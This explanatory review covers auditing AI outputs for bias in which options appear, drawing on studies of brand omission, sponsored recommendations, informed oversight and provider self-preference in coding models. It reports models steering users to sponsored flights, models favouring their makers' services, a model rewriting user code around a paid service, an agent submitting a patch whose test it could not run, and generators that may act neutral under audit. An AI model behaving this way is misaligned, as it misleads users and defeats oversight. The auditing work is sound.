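# Auditing AI-generated plans, code and reports for bias in which options were produced

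## What does a review miss when it looks only at what the AI produced?

AI systems now write many of the plans, programs and reports that people approve, send back or act on. Most of these tasks have many acceptable answers, and the system delivers only one or a few. An auditor looking for bias in which options the AI produced checks whether it systematically favors some, such as certain vendors or methods that are easy to run. Fact-checking is a separate task, because a reviewer can confirm every sentence of a report without learning anything about the alternatives the AI left out.

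Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system to recommend suppliers for a component. The system proposes three, with a price, a delivery time and a defect rate for each. A buyer checks the figures and finds them all correct. But the proposal omits a fourth supplier that sells the same part for less and delivers it faster. The buyer picks the best of the three, so the company pays more than it needed to.

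*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) points out that when the owner of an online store asks a chatbot which payment processor to use, the answer is a ready-made "consideration set", the marketing term for the few brands a buyer seriously compares. The chatbot's selection of brands shapes the owner's choice before the owner compares prices or features.

### Terms

An artifact is the finished plan, code or report under review. The generator is the AI system that produced the artifact, including its prompt, tools and settings, so the same model with a different prompt is a different generator. The option set contains every alternative that someone could have produced for the task. A generator's support is the part of the option set that it has some chance of producing, so an option outside the support never appears, however often the generator runs.

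Generation bias is a generator's systematic tendency to produce some options over others, as distinct from errors in what it says about them. Such a bias can be desirable, as when a generator nearly always proposes suppliers with a safety certificate, which most buyers would welcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which studies influences on language models' decisions that do not appear in the models' stated reasoning, also uses "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions that may or may not be inappropriate.

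Which options a model produces can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models for up to five hiking jacket brands, 40 times each. L.L.Bean, a large American outdoor clothing company, appeared in none of the 240 lists. When the prompts described plausible customers, such as a teacher who leads school field trips and wants something tough and affordable, it appeared in 5.4% of lists. When they used phrases from the company's marketing, it appeared in 88.5%. The models could therefore name L.L.Bean, but the ordinary request rarely, if ever, led them to do so.

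For any single model, zero appearances in 40 runs can't show whether the model is unable to produce a brand or just rarely produces it. An option with a true rate of 7% would still be absent from all 40 runs about one time in twenty. The difference matters in practice because more runs will eventually turn up a brand only if the model can produce it.

### Where the tilt enters

Selection can affect which options the generator comes up with, which it keeps, and which it shows. The generator may never have come up with the missing supplier, may have dropped it after a hasty comparison, or may have kept it but left it out of the final summary. The buyer receives the same three names in each case, but the remedies differ. A log, meaning a record of what the generator tried while producing the artifact, including discarded attempts, would show a supplier that it considered and dropped, but not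 one that it never came up with.

Bias can enter late, when a model chooses among options it has been given. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up language models as flight-booking assistants and gave each a choice of two flights, one costing nearly twice as much as the other. The operator's standing instructions encouraged but did not order the assistant to favor certain sponsoring airlines. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

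*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a mostly different set of models and found an average rate of 46.9% among ten open-weight ones. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. That is a remarkable effect for one short request, but it depends on the model already having both flights to compare. The same request probably wouldn't help the fourth supplier, because the table would leave out an option that never came up.

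The flight experiments also show deliberate bias, introduced through a sponsorship instruction. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so any tendency a model had to favor a particular airline would average out and leave only the effect of that instruction. The bias in the jacket lists looks accidental by comparison, since nobody told the models to favor Patagonia and Arc'teryx over L.L.Bean, or DeWalt drills over Craftsman ones. Across the five product categories that Malthouse and colleagues studied, the best predictor of a brand's prominence was its Google search volume, though they don't claim it is a cause.

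Counting recommendations cannot distinguish accidental bias from paid bias, since both can produce identical numbers. The difference affects how far an auditor can trust a test. Accidental bias will usually show up again when the auditor reruns the generator, but someone who biases a generator on purpose has a reason to make it produce unbiased output whenever a request looks like an audit.

### Why one artifact cannot settle the matter

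Suppose a neutral generator recommends supplier A in 40% of its runs and a biased one does so in 80%, and both write the same report, word for word, whenever they recommend A. A reviewer reading one of these reports can't tell which generator wrote it, however closely they read. The reviewer can only ask how much more often the biased generator would have produced it.

Bayes' rule turns that into arithmetic:

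odds of bias afterwards = odds of bias beforehand × (chance of this artifact from the biased generator ÷ chance of it from the neutral one)

For one report that recommends A, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. If the reviewer initially thinks that one generator in ten is biased (odds of 1 to 9), the report raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. That is high enough to justify looking further, but it is a poor basis for dropping a vendor.

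Now suppose the reviewer has ten reports from separate runs and eight of them recommend A. Each of the eight multiplies the odds by 2. Each of the other two multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. Together:

2⁸ × (1/3)² = 256/9 ≈ 28

The same reviewer goes from 10% to about 76%.

No other way of reading the single report would have avoided this problem. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the total variation distance between two probability distributions as the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Here it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so under any rule for judging one report, the share of biased generators flagged can exceed the share of neutral ones flagged by at most 40 percentage points. Flagging every generator whose report recommends A reaches that limit, since it catches 80% of the biased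 generators and wrongly flags 40% of the neutral ones. With ten reports from each generator, flagging those that recommend A seven or more times catches 88% of the biased generators and wrongly flags about 5% of the neutral ones.

The bias in this example is relatively easy to detect because it is very large, doubling the rate at which the generator recommends A. Even so, it typically takes about 14 reports to multiply the odds that the generator is biased by a hundred. If the biased generator recommended A in 50% of runs instead of 80%, it would take about 225. Most methods for detecting generation bias therefore need either many outputs or a record of the process that produced the output under review.

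This argument applies only to artifacts that both generators can produce. If the neutral generator would never recommend a certain supplier, one report recommending it is enough to show that the neutral generator didn't write it. The argument also assumes that the biased generator leaves no trace in its wording, and real ones might. Still, a trace can be undetectable in any single output but detectable across many. For example, some companies mark their models' text with a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that lets them recognize it later. An "unbiased" watermark leaves the distribution of a single answer unchanged, averaged over the secret keys that control the signal, so one answer gives a reader without the key no evidence of the watermark. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) proves that no detectable watermark can also preserve the distribution across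 repeated answers to the same prompt under one fixed key, so many answers do give that reader evidence.

The factor of 28 holds only if the reviewer singled out supplier A before looking at the reports. A reviewer who collects ten reports and then looks for any pattern will usually find one. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers planted preferences in language models and had an automated auditor question the models in repeated sessions without knowing what to look for. In about a quarter of the sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. A rule that flags a model after any single positive session would have treated these reports as real findings. The researchers instead counted the independent sessions in which the auditor reported the same preference.

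When an auditor compares two generators, or one generator before and after a change, a single answer from each side may differ by chance alone, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They draw a batch of answers from each side and measure how similar the answers are within each batch and across the two. Then they shuffle the answers between the batches to see how often chance produces as large a gap. Their test detects only differences that its similarity measure picks up, so a negative result does not show that the two sides behave identically. A measure of overall meaning might well miss a single changed supplier name in a ten-page report, so an auditor who cares about supplier names should count them.

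A reviewer can still find that a particular proposal is deficient by examining it alone. The buyer who searches the market and finds the fourth supplier has shown that the shortlist lacks a good option. But a neutral generator also overlooks good suppliers sometimes. To determine whether this one tends to overlook them, and which ones, the reviewer needs to know what proposals it would have written on other occasions.

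### Unbiased compared with what?

The calculation took the 40% as given. A real auditor has to find a source for that number, and the verdict can change with the choice of source.

One source is a fixed list that someone compiles without the generator's help. Malthouse and colleagues took theirs mainly from commercial data on brand strength and market share. They insist on independence for a good reason: a list built only from the model's own answers would leave out exactly the brands that the model never names. (They did add some brands that appeared in trial runs, which lengthens the list and hides no omission.)

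A list has its own omissions, though. Żatuchin, who is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, put 250 questions to three AI systems and tracked ten brands per industry. For 7.6% of the questions, every tracked brand appeared in fewer than half of the answers. A provisional reading of the full answers suggests that most of these apparent gaps in the market arose because the systems were naming companies that Żatuchin had not put on the list.

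Equal shares make a cleaner baseline when the options are equivalent. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in recommendations, offers models ten skincare products that differ only in brand name, one real and nine invented. If brand names had no effect, a model would recommend each product about 10% of the time, so the real brand's rate divided by 10% measures the advantage of a familiar name. This baseline doesn't suit actual suppliers, because they differ in price and quality and a good generator would recommend some more often than others.

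Other models can also serve as the baseline, as in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), a study of whether coding models favor their own makers' services. This is inexpensive and needs no list, but it can't detect a bias that all the models share. All six models in the jacket experiment left out L.L.Bean, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed the omission. Human experts might catch it, but they also have habits and favorite vendors. Purchasing managers who all know the same twenty firms would probably not notice that a shortlist leaves out a firm they don't know.

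Ideally, the buyer would compare the AI's shortlist with the results of a search that examined every supplier and ranked them correctly. Researchers can make this kind of comparison when they build the test themselves. For example, if two flights have comparable schedules and one is half the price, the right answer is clear. Outside such tests, someone has to carry out the full search, and anyone who has done that has little need for the AI's shortlist.

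Whether a set of recommendations looks biased depends on the baseline. In the cruise category, Viking appeared in every list that Malthouse and colleagues collected, while the models almost never recommended Disney, although Disney scores 111 and Viking 70 on a standard measure of how readily a brand comes to mind. That is a large bias relative to public familiarity, but it may not be a bias at all if the baseline is what suits a retired couple.

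### The informed oversight problem

A version of this difficulty also arises in training AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called it the informed oversight problem. If an overseer trains an AI by rating its work, the ratings help only if the overseer can tell good work from bad. Christiano's plagiarism example shows how even a capable overseer can fail to do this. An AI with access to a library is asked to write an original analysis, but it may instead copy from a book the overseer has never read. The essay reads well either way, and the overseer cannot tell from the text where it came from.

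Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the example of a system that copies a novel and rewrites it just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice the copying at once, but it is hard to know which book to compare. They conclude that it isn't enough for the overseer to be smarter than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

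A variant by jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, comes closer to generation bias. The overseer wants a string of bits that is *not* the output of a certain scrambling function on a certain kind of input. The function is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to run backwards. The AI is supposed to pick the bits at random. The overseer cares how the AI chose the string, but cannot tell from the string whether the AI picked it at random or produced it with the function.

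The supplier case is harder than the copied novel or the scrambling function because a neutral generator and a biased one produce the same report, so no amount of computing on that report can reveal the bias. In the other two cases, the novel's original is somewhere in the library, and a computer of unlimited power could in principle work through the function's inputs.

Christiano suggested a remedy that also applies here, which is to have the system submit a second document to help the overseer judge its work. For the novel, this would be a list of the books it draws on, and for the suppliers, a list of the firms that the generator considered and rejected. Taylor et al. see two obstacles. Nobody knows what form such a document should take to expose misconduct that the overseer has not thought of, and the system needs a reason to fill it in honestly when doing so lowers its score.

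William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, replied to Christiano with a scheme based on penalties. The overseer checks the essay against a small random selection of books and, if there is a match, imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding one. If copying gains the AI one point and the check catches it one time in a thousand, any penalty above a thousand points makes copying lose points on average. The scheme works only if some selection of books would expose the copying and the AI understands its odds of being caught.

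Saunders acknowledges that the penalty has an awkward side effect. An AI trying to avoid accidental resemblance would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, since so many people have written about Shakespeare. The penalty also does little to stop accidental bias from leaving options out, because it deters an AI only from actions it knows the overseer forbids. A generator that favors famous brands because of its training data has no such knowledge.

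### Judging the output and judging the process

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines the thing produced, and process-focused to the extent that it examines whatever produced it. For example, someone judging a string theory textbook could read it and try to follow the claims, which is output-focused, or ask about the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused. Most real judgments mix the two.

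Judging an AI's output depends more on judging the AI than it seems to. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The alibi is good evidence only because people like Bob can rarely invent a story that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence. Under Bayes' rule, how strongly an output counts as evidence depends on how often an untrustworthy source would have produced it, and the reviewer has to learn that from something other than the output.

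Carlsmith's other example, code review, works the same way. A manager's checks may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee is hiding. Good evidence that the employee is not hiding anything would make the same checks adequate. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence may be harder to get for AI systems than for human colleagues, whose intentions people are used to judging.

In another respect, AI systems are easier to audit than human consultants, because an auditor who can reset the generator and pay for the runs can request the same shortlist two hundred times, with no memory of earlier requests carried over. The auditor can also change the circumstances between runs. Replay, for example, runs the generator again with the same prompt on resampled data. Another method, process supervision, judges each step of the AI's work as well as the final result. Even an auditor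 who reads only outputs can learn something about the process, since a tally of the names in two hundred supplier proposals estimates how the generator chooses.

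## How well do human and AI reviewers notice what is missing?

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice that a list of possibilities is incomplete. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Risk analysts draw fault trees for hazards too new to have a track record, such as buried nuclear waste. The experiment used a more familiar problem, a car that won't start.

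### A fault tree with missing branches

The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of 93 students saw this version, another 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups were asked to estimate how many of every 100 delays due to a car not starting come from each branch shown.

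Students who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The full-tree group put 7.8% of delays there and another 39% on the starting, ignition and mischief branches, so students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14.0% (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). Students who saw the other shortened tree should have put 61.1% there but put 22.7%. These benchmarks come from other students' estimates rather than repair records, so the experiment shows whether the groups' estimates were consistent but not whether they were accurate.

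Deleting the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100% estimates what the first of these groups would have answered if the missing causes did not exist: 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for everything else. These students' actual averages were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%.

They gave these answers even though they had been told in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A line at the end of an AI's shortlist saying that other suppliers exist may have just as little effect. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. Similarly, a project plan could look safer if it leaves out some of the risks.

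Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did somewhat better. Those who saw the full tree put 6.0% under "all other problems". Those whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have put 44.1% there but put only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

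Unlike the participants in the car experiment, who could have remembered that ignitions fail, a buyer who has never heard of the fourth supplier cannot rely on memory to notice that it is missing.

### Why people overlook the gap

Slovic and colleagues treat the result as a case of availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A diagram that lists dead batteries and empty fuel tanks, but not a faulty ignition switch, brings the listed problems to mind.

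Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation alongside two others, ambiguity and credibility. The ambiguity explanation is that people are unsure where an unlisted cause belongs and file it under a listed branch, for example by counting a bad starter motor as a battery problem. The credibility explanation is that people assume whoever drew the tree gave every important cause its own branch. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and separately observed which causes people came up with.

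If reviewers miss omitted options because of availability, writing down their own options before opening the AI's report should help. If the cause is credibility, a polished report from a trusted system could make the problem worse.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. The number of entries on a list would then affect the answers, whatever the entries were. This can't fully explain the car experiment. In a tree with four branches, each branch would start at 25%. If the students believed that "all other problems" deserved 46.8%, adjusting too little would still have left them above 25%, but they answered 14.0%. They must also have overlooked some of the missing causes.

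Researchers have tried to correct for this pull towards equal shares. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgment as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief about all the events, and uses the model to look for better ways to elicit probabilities. The paper deals with continuous quantities, such as next year's sales, whose range an analyst can write down in full beforehand. Correcting the probabilities assigned to suppliers on a shortlist does not identify the suppliers missing from it.

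### Omissions in AI-written code

Code reviewers have an advantage because they usually have a written request describing what the program should do. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 attempts by a coding agent running GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in ten open-source Python projects. Official tests, which the reviewers could not see, showed that 101 were defective. In 76 of these, the agent left something out, such as a branch or a check. In 16 it changed no code, and in 9 it broke something that used to work.

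One omission was in a patch for Django, a framework for building websites. Setting Django's `isnull` option to True finds the database records in which a certain field is empty, and setting it to False finds those in which the field is filled. The agent was asked to make Django reject any other value. Its patch raised an error whenever the value was `not in (True, False)`.

That looks right, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, and `in` tests for equality, so the patch accepts 1 as a member of the pair. A type check would have stopped it.

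The agent had also written a test that passes in the value 1 and expects an error. That test would have exposed the flaw, but the agent could not get it to run for technical reasons and submitted the patch anyway. A reviewer who skims the patch sees an edit in the right place, an explicit check, and a test for the exact behavior requested.

Guo and colleagues gave the attempts to six AI reviewers. All six were older or smaller models than GPT-5.4, so the results may understate what the strongest current models can do. Each reviewer could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain". The catch rate is the share of defective patches that a reviewer rejects, and over-rejection is the share of acceptable patches that it rejects. Both measures are needed because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting every patch.

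Reviewers given only the request and the patch accepted almost everything. In a preliminary set of 32 Django attempts, the smallest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted all nine patches with omissions, and GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of 27%. A separate collection included 137 submissions with no code changes. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 64 of these, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 126.

Reviewers still missed omissions when they were given the agent's full log. One of them, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, caught only 17%. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors with full research records also struggled, barely beating chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

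Next, the researchers gave the reviewers organized notes that matched the changed code to the requirements and listed work that might be missing. Nobody had checked whether these notes were correct. Finally, they showed the reviewers the results of the official tests. The table gives the rates on 122 further attempts, of which 90 were defective.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch rate, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
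|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

A reviewer who rejected patches at random would reject good and bad patches at the same rate. With the unchecked notes, none of the six reviewers had a catch rate more than ten percentage points above its over-rejection rate, and two had a catch rate slightly below it. The notes made reviewers more likely to reject patches but not much better at telling good patches from bad ones.

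The Django patch shows how this happens. Llama-3.1-8B accepted it when it saw the patch alone, was uncertain when it saw the full log, and rejected it with the notes. One of the notes was that this way of testing for True and False "can be surprising for 0/1". But with the same kind of notes, it also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches.

Guo and colleagues present the near-perfect scores with official results as an upper bound, because the official tests also determined which patches counted as defective, so a reviewer could score 100% by copying the result. The scores do show that most of these reviewers can use a decisive answer when they have one, though Qwen-2.5-72B often could not. In a follow-up, the researchers examined 198 cases in which it had rejected a good patch. In 173 of them, its explanation contradicted the evidence it quoted, typically by claiming that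 tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed.

### Naming the missing item

The researchers could not choose what was missing from real patches, so they also made artificial omissions. They deleted one branch from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. With the organized notes, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions and Llama-3.1-8B caught 7%. When the researchers added a note that named the missing item, both models caught all 15.

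An empty section in the same format did not produce this gain, so the gain came from the name itself. Similarly, in the car experiment, students who saw an ignition branch attributed 14% of the failures to it, while students who didn't see one mostly left ignition out of their estimates.

The researchers knew what to name because they had deleted it themselves. With automatically produced structural evidence, reviewers caught only 27% of omissions of this type. Asking the agent what it left out can also help. The agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions, but this approach depends on the agent being honest.

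Guo and colleagues also built a version that works without the official tests. It rejects a patch if the patch changes no code or causes an error that a static check detects. Otherwise, another model writes a test based on the request and the patch. The system keeps this test only if it fails on the original code, as a test for missing behavior should. It then runs the test on the patched code and accepts the patch if the test passes or rejects it if the test fails. Llama-3.1-8B reviews any patches still undecided.

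On 121 of the further attempts, this system caught 76% of the defective patches but wrongly rejected 66% of the good ones. Those rates include 13 patches on which it gave no verdict. Among the other 108, it rejected 82% of the defective patches and 84% of the good ones, so a rejection was practically no evidence of a patch's quality. It made 36 errors on those 108 patches, whereas rejecting them all would have produced only 25. It did better on 59 attempts by another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the corresponding rates were 92% and 77%.

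The model-written tests were more informative when they failed than when they passed. Of the patches that failed, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all patches in the set. Of those that passed, 30% were acceptable, compared with 26% overall. One defective patch passed because the model's test covered one required behavior but missed others. The system wrongly rejected 21 good patches, 19 of which had gone to Llama-3.1-8B because the automatic checks were inconclusive.

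### Missing requirements and missing alternatives

Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement "groundable" when an independent check available to the reviewer can settle whether the work meets it. The Django omission is groundable because the request requires the code to reject everything except True and False. A reviewer who suspects that the code accepts 1 can run it to check.

The supplier shortlist has no rule of this kind. The buyer asked for suppliers and received three real ones with accurate prices, so the proposal meets the request in full, and omitting the fourth supplier fails no test. If somebody names that supplier, the buyer can easily compare its price and delivery time with the others. But someone has to think of it first, and the experiment with 15 artificial omissions did not test that step because it provided the name.

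Code can have missing alternatives too. Several different patches would satisfy the Django request and pass the official tests, so those tests can't show whether an agent keeps choosing the same approach when a better one exists.

The difference also appears in scientific peer review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Their article reproduces criticisms of one paper on simulating molecules. An AI reviewer checked the paper's code against a written standard, quoting a warning from the software library's documentation, and objected that the code had no safeguard for a calculation that can break down. A human reviewer objected that one figure should have included a comparison with another simulation method because that method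 is in common use, a suggestion that required knowledge of the field.

Those single examples don't show that AI reviewers are bad at suggesting alternatives. About 26% of the issues that the AI reviewers raised were ones that no human reviewer had raised. But criticisms overlapped by 21% between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer will therefore probably add fewer new suggestions of possible omissions in a report than a second person would.

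A buyer can make some missing alternatives count as missing requirements by writing a stricter request. If the buyer asks for every certified supplier within 300 miles, leaving one out is a defect that anyone can find by checking the certification register. This works only for the kinds of options the buyer thought of. A shortlist that passes the check would still leave out a supplier of a different material that would do the same job.

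## How can a skewed choice of tools or a drop in quality be detected in AI-written code?

A request for code often leaves open which company's product to use. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that publishes a batch of messages through a managed messaging service, which a cloud company runs on its own machines. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM each sell such a service, and a function that uses any of them correctly does what the developer asked.

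Suppose a model made by Amazon writes a thousand functions of this kind and uses Amazon's services in 400 of them, while models from unconnected companies would have used Amazon's services in 250. Every function passes review, yet about 150 more of them depend on Amazon than if another company's model had written them. This may cause the developers trouble later, because switching providers means rewriting code.

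A reviewer can find a hard-coded password in a file, but the file does not show whether the model makes that mistake more often for some customers than for others. An auditor can look for such a difference in quality, or for a skewed choice of tools, by giving the same request to other models and comparing how often each makes the same mistake or choice. The auditor can also run a counterfactual test, which gives the same model two requests that differ only in one detail that should not matter.

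### Comparison with control models

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* introduces VIBench, a benchmark that tests whether models favor the services of the companies behind them. It covers 20 scenarios, such as text-to-speech, file storage and log queries, where several providers offer comparable services. Each scenario has four small tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain description, a partly written file with gaps, and a description followed by a list of suitable services. Each model answers every prompt five times, producing 1,200 pieces of code.

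Ten of the 13 models come from companies with a stake in the answer: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, which the researchers group with Microsoft because of the two companies' close ties. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, serve as controls because their makers have no known tie to those providers. The measure is a subtraction:

bias toward own provider = share of the model's code that uses its own provider − average share of the controls' code that uses the same provider

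The researchers calculate this for each scenario and then average the results, weighting each scenario by its number of outputs. A file that uses two providers counts as half a file for each.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google services in 47.0% of its code. The control models, which have no tie to Google, did so in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of theirs, an average of 28.2%. The bias is therefore 47.0 − 28.2 = 18.8 percentage points, the largest that the researchers found when models simply answered a prompt. Without controls, an auditor might have attributed the whole 47.0% to favoritism.

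Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias toward their own provider. The bias was 12.2 points for Amazon's Nova Pro, 7.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and about 3 for each of three others. Gemini 2.5 Pro (−4.5 points) and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite (−13.8) were significantly biased against their own provider.

Nova-2 Lite used Amazon in 11.8% of its code and Google in 44.7%. The same subtraction for Google gives 44.7 − 28.2 = 16.5 points, almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 18.8. So a model can lean heavily toward Google without being owned by Google, and ownership may not explain Gemini's result either. The researchers make no claim about causes or intent.

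The result also depends on which models are used as controls. The bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash would be 13.3 points with Mistral's model as the only control and 28.1 with only xAI's Grok, and it stays positive for every combination of the three controls. The bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranges from −10.0 to +4.8, so an auditor could report a positive or a negative bias by choosing different controls.

A program identified which provider each piece of code used by searching for telltale keywords. Two of the researchers labeled 400 samples by hand, and the program agreed with 99.5% of the final labels. They had refined the program with those same labels, though, so it probably does slightly worse on new code.

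### From single files to whole projects

The researchers then had models build ten-file projects as agents, which can use tools and run code. Four files in each project matched the four tasks in the first experiment, so the two settings are directly comparable.

| Model | Own-provider share, direct | Bias, direct | Own-provider share, agent | Bias, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | +18.8 | 71.4% | +39.2 |
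| Nova Pro | 37.9% | +12.2 | 53.1% | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% | +7.9 | 38.1% | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | −4.5 | 48.5% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | +0.5 | 26.8% | +6.9 |

An auditor who tested only direct answers would have cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bias also varied with the agent software. When the prompt listed no services, Nova Pro's bias was 51.0 points in one agent program and 26.2 in another. An audit therefore has to test the model with the tools its developers use.

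This measure can rise because the controls changed their behavior, even if the model under test did not. GPT-5.4 used Microsoft and OpenAI services about equally often in both settings, but its measured bias rose because the controls used those services less when working as agents, in 19.9% of their code instead of 27.2%.

Four later files in each project had little to do with the first one. In the messaging project, for example, they summarized results, checked text for unsafe content, translated it and stored records. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 75.6% of its runs, and in those runs Google's share of the later files was 90.3%.

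That figure also needs a baseline, since Google might suit every part of some projects. The researchers looked at cases in which Gemini and all three controls had used Google in the first file of the same project. In later files, Gemini used Google 91.7% of the time and the controls used it 45.2% of the time. Only 51 of Gemini's 149 Google-first runs could be matched with the controls in this way. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 48.9% and 46.5%, a gap that could easily be chance.

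A further experiment gives better evidence because the researchers picked the first provider themselves. They gave three models a first file that used this provider and let them write the rest. In the later files, the models kept using it 78.2% of the time when it was the model's own provider and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor.

An early choice carries over to later files, so ten files from one project provide far less evidence than ten independent observations. The researchers therefore treated each project as one unit when they calculated margins of error. A company that audits its own code should do the same.

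### Listing the alternatives

Listing the alternatives in the prompt can reduce a model's bias or increase it. For direct answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias fell from 30.9 points under the plain description to −3.5 when the alternatives were listed. But bias rose from 1.0 to 9.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 4.9 to 16.8 for Nova Pro, and from zero to 9.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash.

Under the plain description, Qwen and the controls hardly ever used Alibaba's services, which may explain why no difference appeared. When the list offered Alibaba as an option, Qwen chose it more often than the controls did. A test that uses only ordinary prompts can miss this kind of preference.

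In agent work, the list barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias (39.3 points without it and 39.1 with it) but cut Nova Pro's from 51.0 to 10.6. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* reports that no paired comparison of prompt formats stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. This seems inconsistent with Gemini's 34-point change, unless those comparisons combine results across models.

The list of providers can also steer the choice. Agents used their own maker's services in 67.3% of their code when the list put that provider first and in 30.2% when it came last. When the list left the provider out, the share fell to 0.7%, even though the prompt allowed any suitable service. VIBench rotates the order in its main experiments, and any audit that uses such a list should do the same.

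### Services replaced in existing code

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, covered seven models and 30 scenarios but had no controls. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly everything. The median index was 0.80. In speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers.

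The Gini index measures how concentrated a model's choices are among a few providers, but it doesn't identify those providers, because swapping two providers' names leaves it unchanged. In the VIBench data, it had practically no correlation with bias toward a model's own provider.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' choices with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In code for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon more than 30% of the time but Microsoft only 2%. Market share is a debatable standard, but popularity alone evidently does not explain the models' choices.

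More worryingly, the researchers found that models sometimes switched providers in code that users had already written. When one researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program built on Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, Gemini rewrote the program around Google's paid speech service, while GPT-3.5 only fixed the bug. Across 571,057 answers to requests that included code, the models switched providers in 11,582, or 2.0%. Switches were most common in debugging and translation into another programming language. The rate was only 0.3% for requests to add tests or new functions.

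When an AI replaces the service in a user's code with another, the bias is the easiest kind to catch, because the original code shows which service the user wanted. A script that compares the imported libraries before and after the AI's edit would flag most replacements. People reading the code catch fewer of them. In one user study, 87% of participants missed the replacement and accepted the code.

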